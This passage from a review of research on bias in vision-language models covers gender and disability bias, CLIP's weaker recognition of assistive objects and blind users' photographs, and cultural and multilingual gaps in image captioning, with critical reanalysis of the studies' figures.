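| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 48.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Even an unbiased model would score a little above zero, because two sets of 500 stories always differ somewhat by chance. But the differences in the stories follow gender stereotypes, with more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female ones. The bias scores on the exam are very low, which means a user's apparent gender hardly affected accuracy.

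GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o on all three tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than its predecessor on two of them. Post-training for safety doesn't reliably explain the differences between models. Google reported safety measures for Gemma 3, yet the model often scored worse than open models whose developers reported none. Hirota and colleagues suspect that commercial models benefit from continuous monitoring and correction, but they couldn't test this.

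Pictures may also bring out biases that do not appear when the same facts are given in words. In *Edu-MMBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated portraits of students who differed in race, gender, family income, hobbies or health. They asked GPT-4o to choose between equally qualified students, once from written descriptions and once from portraits. For race, its choices split about 51 to 49 with text and 69 to 31 with portraits (0.009 and 0.187 away from even). Bias rose less for income and health, and gender showed no significant bias either way.

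A written description names the student's race, which may trigger caution the model learned in post-training, while a portrait only shows it. The portraits may also have differed in other ways, since they came from an image generator with its own biases. Li and colleagues made this comparison only with GPT-4o.

The main tests covered ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When choosing between candidates, most models favoured students from poorer families, contrary to the expected bias, but they also favoured healthy students, treating good health as a sign of academic potential. Post-training may have contributed to the preference for poorer students, but the experiment didn't test that.

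### Disabled applicants in invented conversations

Naming a group does not always make a model careful, especially when the task is not a direct question. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a job applicant. The applicant was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles added a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B wrote 2,820 conversations in total.

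After comparing GPT-5's labels with their own, the researchers used it to check each conversation for eight kinds of harm. These included treating disabled people as helpless, praising them as inspiring merely for being disabled, and valuing them mainly for an employer's diversity figures (tokenism). At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled applicants. Every such conversation that Llama 3.1 wrote treated the applicant as dependent or incapable.

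The criteria are broad enough to count a remark that many readers would find harmless, that blind people can be just as productive with the right tools. The checker also found a harm in 43.3% of the 60 conversations about an applicant with no stated disability or other identity. Because this comparison group is so small, the paper's most striking figure, a 58-fold increase in one harm, may depend on a single conversation in it.

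Adding a marginalised gender or caste, such as Dalit, increased three of the harms by 10–51% on average, compared with 6% for adding a dominant one, such as Brahmin. Tokenism rose most clearly. This comparison is better evidence of a combined effect because both sets of profiles had added identities and differed only in which identities were added. However, a model that portrays a manager as prejudiced may be depicting prejudice that exists in workplaces, and the study did not measure whom the models would hire.

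### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Psychologists have long disputed whether people's scores on implicit tests predict their behavior. The same doubt applies to models, and early work on word vectors gives it some support, since bias measured in the vectors often did not match bias in the applications that used them.

Bai and colleagues tried to answer it with a second test. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. When GPT-4 completed the word test and made the decision in the same prompt, each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the decision would be discriminatory 73% of the time at a score of 1.

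This is weaker support than it looks because the decision used nearly the same words as the word test, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model that has just paired Julia with weddings may stay consistent with that pairing. Bias also shrank, but did not disappear, when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it agreed 91% of the time. But it approved unfavourable assignments for members of marginalised groups 85% of the time and for other people 59% of the time.

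The newer image tests give mixed results on whether bias on one measure predicts bias on another. In Li and colleagues' data, associations and decisions correlated at about 0.73 on average, but how pleasant a model rated a neutral picture after being shown a student did not correlate with its decisions. Some models with nearly neutral associations still made biased choices. Hirota and colleagues found correlations of only −0.11 to 0.21 between their three tasks, so a model that writes stereotyped stories may explain physics equally well to everyone.

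A high score is therefore a good reason to test the task a tool will perform, though a low one gives little reassurance about a different task. The researchers simulated all the decisions in these studies and did not follow any product in use.

### What the maker of an assistive tool sees

A company that builds an app on someone else's model will usually test it by asking some questions and reading the replies, which are the outputs that post-training has polished most. Automatic checks may not help much. Four widely used harm detectors, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, flagged none of the conversations that Phutane and colleagues collected. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own biased answers, it mostly failed to detect the bias.

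Users supply the cues that these experiments relied on when they write in a dialect, or send a photo of themselves and then ask about something else. To find out whether this changes the help they get, a maker could send the same request many times, changing only the dialect or the face, and compare the results. The maker would have to count how often stories make women nurses and men mechanics across many replies, because a single story about a nurse would not show a bias.

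## Recognising the objects and photographs of blind users

An app that describes images for blind people may have to recognise a white cane in a photograph that is dark, tilted or half covered by a thumb. Adding captioned pictures of canes to the training data should help if the model was trained on few of them, but it will not help much if the photograph is too dark to show the cane. To tell whether an error comes from the training data or the photograph, researchers need photographs taken by blind people, and they have mostly used two collections, VizWiz and ORBIT.

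### VizWiz and ORBIT

VizWiz began as a phone app that let blind people take a picture, record a spoken question about it and receive an answer, often from a paid worker online. Over four years from May 2011, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned part of this archive into a public dataset of 31,173 photographs with questions. They used only questions whose askers had agreed to share them, then discarded nearly a third of those. About half of the discarded questions had fewer than two words. Many of the others came with pictures that might identify someone, such as a face, an addressed letter or a prescription. Excluding these pictures protects the users, but it also removes some of the things they most need to read.

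Ten crowd workers in the United States answered each remaining question. They judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable, for example because the picture was too blurred to show the type of soup or did not include the expiry date. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, still calls VizWiz the foundational collection from blind users. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) points out that non-disabled people wrote the labels and captions for the pictures blind people took.

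For *ORBIT* (2021), 67 blind and low-vision people filmed their own belongings on their phones, producing 3,822 videos of 486 objects. The dataset is meant for research on learning objects from a few examples, and for "teachable" recognisers, apps that users train to find their own things. "Clean" videos show an object alone, and "clutter" videos show it among other items. The owners named the objects, so the labels include "my tilly hat upside down" and "my braille displat".

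### CLIP on photographs by blind people

Massiceti's talk was based on *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023). The study tested 25 versions of CLIP, trained on between 1.4 million and 3.8 billion image-text pairs. Each model had to choose the right name for a picture from a list. Accuracy was on average 15.0 percentage points lower on VizWiz and ORBIT than on COCO and Open Images, two collections of photographs from Flickr. The difference ranged from 6.7 points for the largest model to 22.8 points for a small one with little training data.

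The 15-point gap reflects several differences. Blind people photograph different objects from sighted people, frame them differently and, in ORBIT, name them in their own words. A random list of ORBIT names could include both "my airpods" and "apple earpods", which a sighted person might not tell apart either. CLIP does worse on these pictures, but finding out why requires comparisons that isolate each difference.

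For one of these, three people sorted ORBIT's objects into 55 that assist blind people, which the study calls disability objects, and 431 others. They considered 42 of the 55, such as guide canes and Braille displays, exclusive to blind people. CLIP had to pick each object's name from 20 options, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The incorrect options all came from different kinds of everyday objects, which avoids the problem with the airpods.

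| Type of object | Accuracy, clean videos | Accuracy, clutter videos |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Those exclusive to blind people | 36.5% | 22.6% |

Disability objects were 17.1 points behind other objects in clean videos and 25.1 points behind in cluttered ones. The paper's text gives 21.1 points for clean videos, but that is the average across clean and cluttered videos. The videos of both types of object came from the same group of photographers and phones, so the gap has more to do with the objects themselves.

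Larger training sets did not close the gap. In clean videos, it was 15.7 points for models trained on fewer than 100 million pairs and 14.5 points for those trained on more than a billion. In cluttered videos, it was 20.3 points for the smaller training sets and 26.2 points for the larger ones.

The sorting put "dog poo" among the objects exclusive to blind people and two white canes among the everyday objects, one of them labelled "white came". These errors are too few to explain the gap. CLIP also recognised some disability objects much better than others. White canes, a dog lead and a braille display (labelled "braille displat") were among the best recognised. The worst recognised included liquid level indicators, which signal that a cup is nearly full, and the Victor Reader Stream, a talking-book player whose name gives little idea of what it looks like.

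### Counting assistive objects in captions

Massiceti and colleagues suspected that captions in the training data rarely name these objects. They searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B for 222 terms for disability objects and 312 terms for everyday ones. In LAION-2B they found 70,939 and 1,550,043 mentions. Dividing each total by its number of search terms gives

$$\frac{1{,}550{,}043 / 312}{70{,}939 / 222} \approx \frac{4{,}968}{320} \approx 15.6$$

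The other two collections gave 16.8 and 16.5, so the paper reports that disability objects occur 16 to 17 times less often.

This ratio depends heavily on the choice of search terms. An early search found few disability objects, so the researchers added more ways to name them, including "speech-enabled labelling device". They used about 17 terms for each kind of disability object and fewer than three for each kind of everyday object. A term nobody uses adds no mentions but increases the number they divide by, which makes the objects look rarer.

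The supplement to *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* lists 13 kinds of disability object and 110 kinds of everyday object. The average is 5,457 mentions per kind of disability object and 14,091 per kind of everyday object, only 2.6 times as many. But glasses account for 68,169 of the 70,939 mentions of disability objects, and the search terms for glasses included "glass", "frame" and "optical", so a caption about a picture frame could count as a mention of a disability object.

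| Comparison in LAION-2B | Everyday mentions for each disability mention |
|---|---|
| Per search term, as in the paper | 15.6 |
| Per kind of object | 2.6 |
| Per kind of object, without glasses as a disability object | 61 |
| Median kind of object | 60 |

The median disability object is the guide cane, with 79 mentions, and the median for everyday objects is about 4,700.

Even these larger ratios are doubtful, because the search seems to have missed most names made of two nouns. The published procedure extracts phrases made of any number of adjectives and a single noun, so it would split "guide cane" and "phone charger" into separate words. Phone chargers have 13 mentions and game controllers 29, fewer than guide canes. The totals are also implausibly low. Cars and vehicles have 84,568 mentions in 2.3 billion captions, while the word "man" alone occurs 21 million times. The program probably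 counted each different phrase only once, so "red car" added one mention however many captions contained it.

Liquid level indicators are surely rare on the web, but this count cannot show how much rarer assistive objects are than everyday ones. Searching again for complete names and counting every occurrence would give a better estimate.

### Five pictures instead of a name

An experiment with example pictures gives better evidence of what CLIP lacks. Instead of comparing a picture with names, Massiceti and colleagues compared it with a few other pictures of each object. They averaged the vectors of the examples:

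$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces for example $i$ of object $c$, and $K$ is the number of examples. A new picture gets the label of the object whose average vector is nearest. This few-shot classification needs neither the text encoder nor any retraining of CLIP. The researchers also tried keeping the text encoder and replacing the bare object names with descriptions written by GPT-4. They did this in two ways, and the table includes the better one.

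| Method | Disability objects, clean | Everyday objects, clean | Gap, clean | Gap, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 points | 25.1 points |
| GPT-4 description | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 points | 15.2 points |
| Five example pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 points | 14.6 points |

With five examples, the gap in clean videos almost disappeared, so CLIP's image encoder must already produce fairly distinct vectors for canes and Braille displays. The weak part was the connection between the picture and the name, as one would expect if few training captions used the name. The descriptions also support this explanation because they narrowed the gap without any new pictures, although a little of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on everyday objects.

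In cluttered pictures, the gap between disability objects and other objects stayed at 14 to 15 points even with 40 examples. It stayed near 18.5 points for models trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs, but for those trained on more than a billion it fell to 12.3 with five examples and 11.0 with 40. Large-scale training therefore made the examples more effective, though it had not closed the gap when CLIP relied on names. CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture, so other objects in it affect the result, but this does not explain why clutter affects disability objects more.

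Each object in ORBIT belongs to one user, so the experiment resembles using an app that has learned to recognise its owner's cane. Its results are weaker evidence of how well an app would recognise an unfamiliar device in a shop or at a friend's house. Filming the examples is also extra work for the user, unless the app's maker supplies them.

### Words for colour and words for touch

Blind people often describe objects by their feel, so Massiceti and colleagues also tested CLIP's response to different adjectives. Three people labelled each of 208 ORBIT objects with a colour and a material, as in "yellow mug" or "plastic cup". CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate with colours than with materials. In clean videos, adding the material to an object's name slightly lowered the average similarity between the text and the picture.

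Captions in the three training collections mentioned colours about four times as often as materials, after adjustment for the number of words on each list. Two-noun names affect this count less, because the search terms were single words. The imbalance in the captions may explain part of the difference, but material is also harder to see than colour, and a material word may narrow the choice less. If half the objects on a list are plastic, for example, "plastic" rules out only the other half. To test the effect of the captions, researchers would need to train one model on more captions that name materials and compare it with another trained on the original mix.

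### Blur, bad light and hidden objects

People had marked faults such as blur in the VizWiz photographs and the clean ORBIT videos. Massiceti and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each fault changes CLIP's accuracy with the others held constant. The effects below are averages over the 25 models, in percentage points.

| Fault | ORBIT frames affected | Effect in ORBIT | VizWiz photos affected | Effect in VizWiz |
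|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 33% | −11 | 38% | −1 |
| Rotated or unusual view | 16% | −9 | 17% | −8 |
| Object partly hidden | 13% | −9 | 2% | −14 |
| Too bright | 4% (with too dark) | −23 (with too dark) | 5% | −3 |
| Too dark | Included above | Included above | 4% | −5 |

The paper's text gives the effect of lighting in VizWiz as 8 points, which appears to be the sum of the separate effects of too much and too little light. Bad framing seemed to improve accuracy in ORBIT. Users began each video with the phone close to the object, which cut off its edges but made it easier to recognise.

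Lighting has the largest effect in ORBIT but affects few frames. Multiplying each fault's effect by the share of pictures that have it gives a rough estimate of how much it lowers average accuracy. In ORBIT, blur lowers it by about 3.6 points (11 × 0.33) and bad lighting by about 1 point. All the faults in the table together account for about 7 points in ORBIT and between 2 and 3 in VizWiz. Poor picture quality therefore explains only part of the 15-point difference from web images, which have some faults too.

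Image faults explain even less of the difference between disability objects and everyday ones. In ORBIT, 30% of the frames with disability objects were blurred, compared with 33% of the others, and only 5% had an unusual viewpoint, compared with 17%. With all the marked faults held equal, accuracy was still 29 points lower for objects exclusive to blind people than for everyday objects. Most faults reduced accuracy about equally for both types. Hiding part of the object lowered accuracy by 9 points for everyday objects and 7 points for those exclusive to blind people. Bad lighting was the exception. It lowered accuracy by about 16 points more for objects exclusive to blind people, but only 205 frames of disability objects had bad lighting.

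### Systems built on CLIP

Massiceti and colleagues next checked three systems that use CLIP. They chose the five disability objects that CLIP recognised best and the five it recognised worst, did the same for everyday objects, and took nine pictures of each.

OWL-ViT finds a named object in a picture and draws a box around it. It found six of the ten everyday objects in all nine pictures, but only three of the ten disability objects. Its confidence scores for correct boxes were also about a fifth as high for disability objects as for everyday ones. CLIPSeg, which marks an object's outline, had confidence scores about half as high for disability objects. An app that hides results below a fixed confidence level could therefore leave out a cane that the model had located correctly.

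The researchers also asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, to draw the 20 objects. It drew everyday objects correctly in 74 of 80 images and disability objects in 18 of 80. It drew walking sticks for "guide cane" and rivers or books for "Victor Reader Stream". DALL-E 2 builds its pictures from CLIP's image vectors, but some of these failures may come from its own additional training. With only 20 objects, the exact rates for all three systems are uncertain.

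Image generators have since improved. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked ten blind and low-vision people in the UK what makes a picture of an assistive object acceptable. They wanted a guide cane to be long and straight, with white sections and a tip, and not to look like a walking stick, which they associated with sighted people. The researchers then generated ten pictures of each object with each of five models and checked them against these criteria.

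| Model | Acceptable guide canes | Acceptable Braille notetakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | 90% | 40% |
| DALL-E 3 | 40% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 40% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 30% | 0% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 0% | 0% |

Ten pictures per model is a small sample, and two people who applied the guide-cane criteria agreed on only 64% of the pictures. Still, the difference between GPT Image-1 and Flux is too large to be due to chance. All of GPT Image-1's unacceptable pictures of notetakers failed because the dots did not form valid Braille, which has cells of two columns and three or four rows.

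Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the pictures, which in effect tested recognition. It agreed with the human checker in 98% of cases on whether a cane had white sections, but in only 39% on whether the Braille was valid. GPT-4o judged the Braille valid in 66% of the notetaker pictures, and the human checker in 10%. When GPT-4o wrote its own criteria for a Braille notetaker, they included a screen, which blind users cannot use and many notetakers lack. A model may recognise the overall shape of an assistive device but get wrong the details that make it usable.

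### Newer models and familiar products

CLIP is old, and most description apps now use models that write text. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested such models on 1,069 ORBIT clips from 51 people, which show household objects as well as assistive ones such as white canes and Braille displays. *From White Canes to Edge AI*, from late 2026, reports that general-purpose models are still weak at recognising assistive objects, but it cites one earlier evaluation for this and did not test newer models.

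Photographs of familiar products make it easier to isolate the effect of picture quality. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) selected 1,859 VizWiz pictures of packaged goods, such as soup and laundry detergent, in which sighted people could identify the product. Four models captioned each picture, and the researchers checked by hand whether each of the 7,436 captions gave the correct product, brand and variety.

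| Picture | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blurred only | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Badly framed only | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotated only | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Two or more faults | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Across all the faulty pictures, GPT-4.1 was right 74.9% of the time and Gemini 71.7%. Missing training data can hardly explain most of this drop in accuracy, because many of the products were well-known American brands and both models did very well on clear pictures. The clear and faulty pictures showed different products, so the drop does not exactly measure the effect of the faults. The pictures also date from the early 2010s, and newer phones may take fewer blurred ones.

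Blur lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 20 points in Garg and colleagues' test, but lowered CLIP's by only one point on VizWiz. The two tests required different amounts of detail. CLIP had to choose a broad category, which is often possible from the shape alone, while GPT-4.1 also had to name the flavour or variety, which is usually printed in small letters. A blurred photograph may be clear enough to identify a can of beans without showing which kind it is.

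When part of a label was missing, the models sometimes filled in the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini recognised Tide Pods, a brand of detergent, from a picture that showed only "Tid" and "DS". Molmo read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk but named another brand, Horizon Organic. Guessing from a fragment works best for products that appear often in the training data. A model that writes descriptions may therefore do worse on a blurred picture of a rare device than CLIP's results suggest, but Garg and colleagues' test could not measure this because it left out unpackaged electronic devices.

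## Image description across cultures, incomes and languages

An accurate caption can still leave out what the user needs. A blind person who photographs a South Korean 500-won coin probably wants to know which coin it is. In an example from *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, a model called it "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight" and added that its inscriptions suggest cultural significance. The caption is correct but omits the coin's country and value.

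A model may describe a Korean coin only as a "coin" because it never learned to recognise it, or because the captions it learned from were just as vague. More pictures of Korean coins would help in the first case, but would do little in the second if their captions also said only "coin".

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Early studies counted wrong names, which are easier to score than vague ones. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial recognition services and one system trained on public data, using Dollar Street photographs of 117 kinds of household object. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched. Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with an income below $50 a month than in homes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United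 States. All six systems gave "food" as their first label for a piece of soap in a Nepali home.

DeVries and colleagues suggested that objects in poorer homes look different and appear in different places. For example, a toothbrush is kept somewhere else if the home has no bathroom. They also blamed training sets that researchers had built by searching the web with English words. Searching Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for the same things in English and Hindi returned visibly different pictures. DeVries and colleagues did not retrain a system to test these explanations, but Pouget and colleagues later did so for English-only filtering.

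Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, used CLIP to rank all the Dollar Street pictures by similarity to each topic's name. If a topic had 100 pictures, they checked how many of those were in the top 100. CLIP missed 86.5% of the pictures from the poorest quarter of the collection. For "toilet paper", it found 7.3% of the pictures from the poorest quarter and 86.5% of those from the richest.

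These figures do not measure how often CLIP would misname an object, because pictures from all homes are ranked together for the same top places. The labels are also a problem, because Dollar Street often files a picture by what people use the object for. "Toilet paper", for example, includes grass, leaves and newspaper, so a model that described the leaves as leaves would be right but would not match the label. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) therefore added two more labels to the pictures. A straw mat filed under "bed" is now also labelled "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping", so researchers can tell whether a model failed to recognise the mat or failed to connect it with sleeping.

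Labels cannot explain the whole gap, since a label like "soap" is equally accurate in any home. More data did not close the gap in Wang and colleagues' largest model either, though the labels affect that result too.

### What blind people want from a caption

Professional photographers took the Dollar Street pictures, so they don't show what blind people photograph or how. For *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) instead hired 165 people to search VizWiz for photographs related to their own culture, choose the best existing caption and suggest a better one. The team kept the images that at least two people had picked, which left 324 images from 60 cultures, with two new captions each.

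More than 96% of the searchers suggested a change to the original caption, though the instructions had invited them to. In the team's examples, the original captions gave specific details for American and Australian banknotes but not for Japanese or Arab ones. A model that imitated these captions perfectly would reproduce this gap. *Cripping AI* (2026) objects more broadly that datasets labelled by sighted people are often built on the assumption that one objective description suits every blind user.

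Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 60 people with visual impairments. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated cultural information in captions 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance, and they tended to prefer short captions. A caption can be both short and culturally informative, since "South Korean 500-won coin" is shorter than a sentence about an elegant bird.

The team then compared captions from six models. Human raters judged those from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate more than 90% of the time, but preferred the captions people had written with culture in mind. That preference is partly a result of the test's design, because raters were instructed to mark down captions that ignored culture. The raters could also see the pictures and had to imagine describing them to a visually impaired friend.

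When asked for cultural detail, four of the six models produced captions that raters preferred to the earlier ones, but scores based on shared wording with human captions mostly fell. Some of the extra text was padding, such as saying that a label was "hinting at the drink's cultural origin". The two commercial models correctly named kimchi, mochi and Indonesian Wayang Golek puppets. However, models confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes, a mistake that could cost a blind person money.

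The set covers foreign objects better than life abroad. VizWiz users asked their questions in English, so the jar of kimchi may well have been photographed in an American kitchen.

### Nine models on cultural captions and 34 languages

Karamolegkou led a second study, the source of the coin example, which began with a survey of 106 blind and low-vision people. Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would do so. When they rated possible problems, misinformation came first and language second, and few saw bias as a major issue. Some wrote that the AI "does not speak my language" or could not identify photographs specific to a culture.

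The study tested 12 openly available models, nine of them on captions and questions. The caption test compared 500 ordinary VizWiz pictures with the 324 cultural ones. The question test used 500 VizWiz questions and their answers, machine-translated into 34 languages. Caption scores are out of 100, and question scores are percentages.

| Model | Ordinary captions | Cultural captions | Questions in English | Questions in 34 languages |
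|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 75.9 | 76.9 | 61.9 | 44.9 |
| Idefics3 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 45.7 | 30.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 65.1 | 39.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 75.0 | 72.8 | 52.9 | 29.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | 71.9 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 36.5 |
| PaliGemma | 81.0 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 72.3 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 40.8 |
| Molmo | 70.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 28.6 |

Five models scored about as well on cultural captions as on ordinary ones, while PaliGemma, LLaVA and Molmo scored 20 to 26 points lower on the cultural ones. A model can maintain its score without naming the cultural item in a picture, such as a coin. The score combines the caption's CLIP similarity to the picture with its CLIP similarity to human captions, and a vague caption can do well on both. When the researchers read 100 captions from the two best models, they found that 31% of Qwen2-VL's and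 33% of Idefics3's were accurate but generic.

PaliGemma and MiniCPM had the highest scores for questions in English, but both had trained on VizWiz questions and answers. Even if they had never seen the test questions, they had learned what a VizWiz answer looks like. The usual scoring rule gives full marks only to an answer that at least three of the ten crowd workers gave in the same words. When asked for the title of a book, nine workers wrote "dog years" and one wrote "dog years: memoir". The first answer gets full marks, the second gets about a third, and a correct full sentence gets nothing. The two models' English scores therefore overstate how much better they understand photographs than other models do.

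The same two models' scores fell the most in other languages, often because they answered in English regardless of the question's language. All nine scores are probably somewhat too low, since checks in seven languages found errors in about one translation in six. The translation program had translated brand names such as Dr Pepper and Diet Coke as if they were ordinary words, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the correct name.

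A shortage of text does not seem to explain the drop for most models, since they did not do much better in German than in Swahili. Qwen2-VL averaged 44.8% in languages with plenty of data, 44.9% in the middle group and 42.9% in those with little. On the 500 questions, LLaVA scored 60.1% in English, 46.5% in German, 43.2% in Swahili and 43.0% in Māori, but only 32.3% in Russian, which has more pages in Common Crawl than German does. The two models trained on VizWiz were the clearest exceptions, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in the languages with little data than in those with plenty.

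One possible explanation is that developers train models to answer questions about images mostly in English, which would hold back German and Māori alike. The shortage would then be in this later stage of training, not in web text. The test may also hide differences between languages. Over a quarter of VizWiz questions are unanswerable, so a model might score nearly that much by always replying, in the right language, that it could not answer. One model gave this reply when asked in Greek for a book's title. The group of languages with little data also contains only Māori, Norwegian, Swahili and Telugu, and Norwegian is closely related to Danish and Swedish, which have more data.

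### Reading Braille

Braille is a clearer example of missing training data. The same study turned English sentences into pictures of Braille, added blur, rotation and other distortions, and asked eight models to transcribe them. The score measures how many short runs of letters and words match the original, with 100 for a perfect copy. Qwen2-VL averaged 73.8, and the other seven scored between 2.0 and 9.9.

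The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, which had scored 8.5, on pictures of Braille paired with the English text. Its score rose to about 85, with improvement typically levelling off after around 30,000 examples. A separate version, trained to answer questions about whole paragraphs of Braille, gave exactly the right answer about half the time. Llama 3.2 had therefore scored poorly at first because it lacked examples, not because it couldn't learn Braille. However, the dots in these pictures were drawn by computer. On embossed paper, the dots are the same colour as the page and are visible only by their shadows, so photographs may be much harder to read.

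The study also found that models that write text share the weakness Massiceti and colleagues had found in CLIP. It tested seven models on naming the objects in ORBIT videos. The best score was 69.8% for general objects and 44.2% for assistive ones.

The same models did worst on questions about things the video did not show, where none scored above 17.7%. These scores probably overstate how often the models invented something, because the only accepted answer was that the video did not contain enough information. A plain "no" would be a reasonable answer to a question such as whether there is a mango in the picture, but it was not accepted.

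### Whether the language model's own reading matters

All these comparisons involve finished models that differ in many ways. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built their own models to test whether the text a language model is trained on before any images are introduced affects how it interprets images. They joined the same CLIP image encoder to two language models of equal size, Llama 2 and Baichuan2. Each had been trained on two trillion tokens, mostly English for Llama 2 and a balanced mix of English and Chinese for Baichuan2. They used the same images to connect the encoder to each language model.

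They measured Western bias as a ratio:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{accuracy on Western examples}}{\text{accuracy on East Asian examples}}$$

A model that is right on 60% of Western examples and 40% of East Asian ones has a bias of 1.5, and an unbiased model scores 1. One task was to answer questions about pictures from each region. Another was to name the emotion a painting evokes, with English speakers' answers as the Western set and Chinese speakers' answers as the East Asian set.

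| Task | Language of the prompt | Llama 2 | Baichuan2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures, English- and Chinese-speaking countries | Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Questions about pictures, wider regions | Chinese | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| Emotions in paintings | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions in paintings | English | 2.20 | 1.98 |

Baichuan2, which was trained on more Chinese text than Llama 2, was less biased on both tasks, and on the paintings it was less biased even when the prompt was in English. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese helped Baichuan2 much more than Llama 2. The words closest to Llama 2's internal states were English even while it was writing Chinese. Adding Chinese captions later in training, when the language model is joined to the image encoder, did not consistently reduce bias in question answering.

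The study reports no significant drop in bias for naming household objects. This may be because recognising soap depends mainly on the image encoder, which both models shared, while identifying a dish or a festival also requires knowledge that a model can learn from text. If so, a developer could improve descriptions of East Asian pictures partly by adding text to the training data, since text is far more plentiful than captioned images.

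The experiment has three weaknesses. Llama 2 and Baichuan2 come from different companies, so language is not the only difference between them. The ratio of Western to East Asian accuracy can also fall because Western accuracy drops. If a model's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% on Western pictures and rose from 40% to 42% on East Asian ones, the ratio would improve from 1.5 to 1.17. The study covers only English and Chinese, and Chinese has far more text than most languages.

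### African pictures and museum objects

Tests from 2026 cover newer models and more places. For *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about 7,500 questions on pictures from their own countries, in English and in their own language. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 78.7% of the time when it had four answers to choose from. It was right 38% of the time when it had to answer without options, as a description app does. The smaller open models scored between 9% and 24% without options. All the models were told which country the picture came from, which raised their scores.

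To separate language from cultural knowledge, Tonja and colleagues compared these results with those from a general knowledge test in the same languages, which also had four options per question.

| Model | General knowledge, English | General knowledge, African languages | Cultural pictures, English | Cultural pictures, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 76.3% |
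| Gemma 3n 4B | 62.2% | 37.6% | 55.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 73.8% | 36.1% | 49.8% | 31.3% |

When the language changed, Qwen scored 38 points lower on general knowledge and 18 points lower on the cultural pictures. The researchers take such differences as a sign that language is the main limitation. But guessing gives 25%, so Qwen's lower starting score on the pictures had less room to fall. On both tests, it lost about three-quarters of its accuracy above 25%. Gemini is a better example of a cultural gap, because it did much worse on African pictures than on general knowledge even in English. When native speakers checked a sample of its open answers, it did better in African languages than in English, perhaps because those languages have names for local things.

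In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the coin problem more directly by testing how much information about a particular object its description preserves. Five models, the newest being Gemini 3 Flash Preview, described 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. An image generator turned each description back into a picture. GPT-4.1-mini then named the culture each picture seemed to come from, without access to the description.

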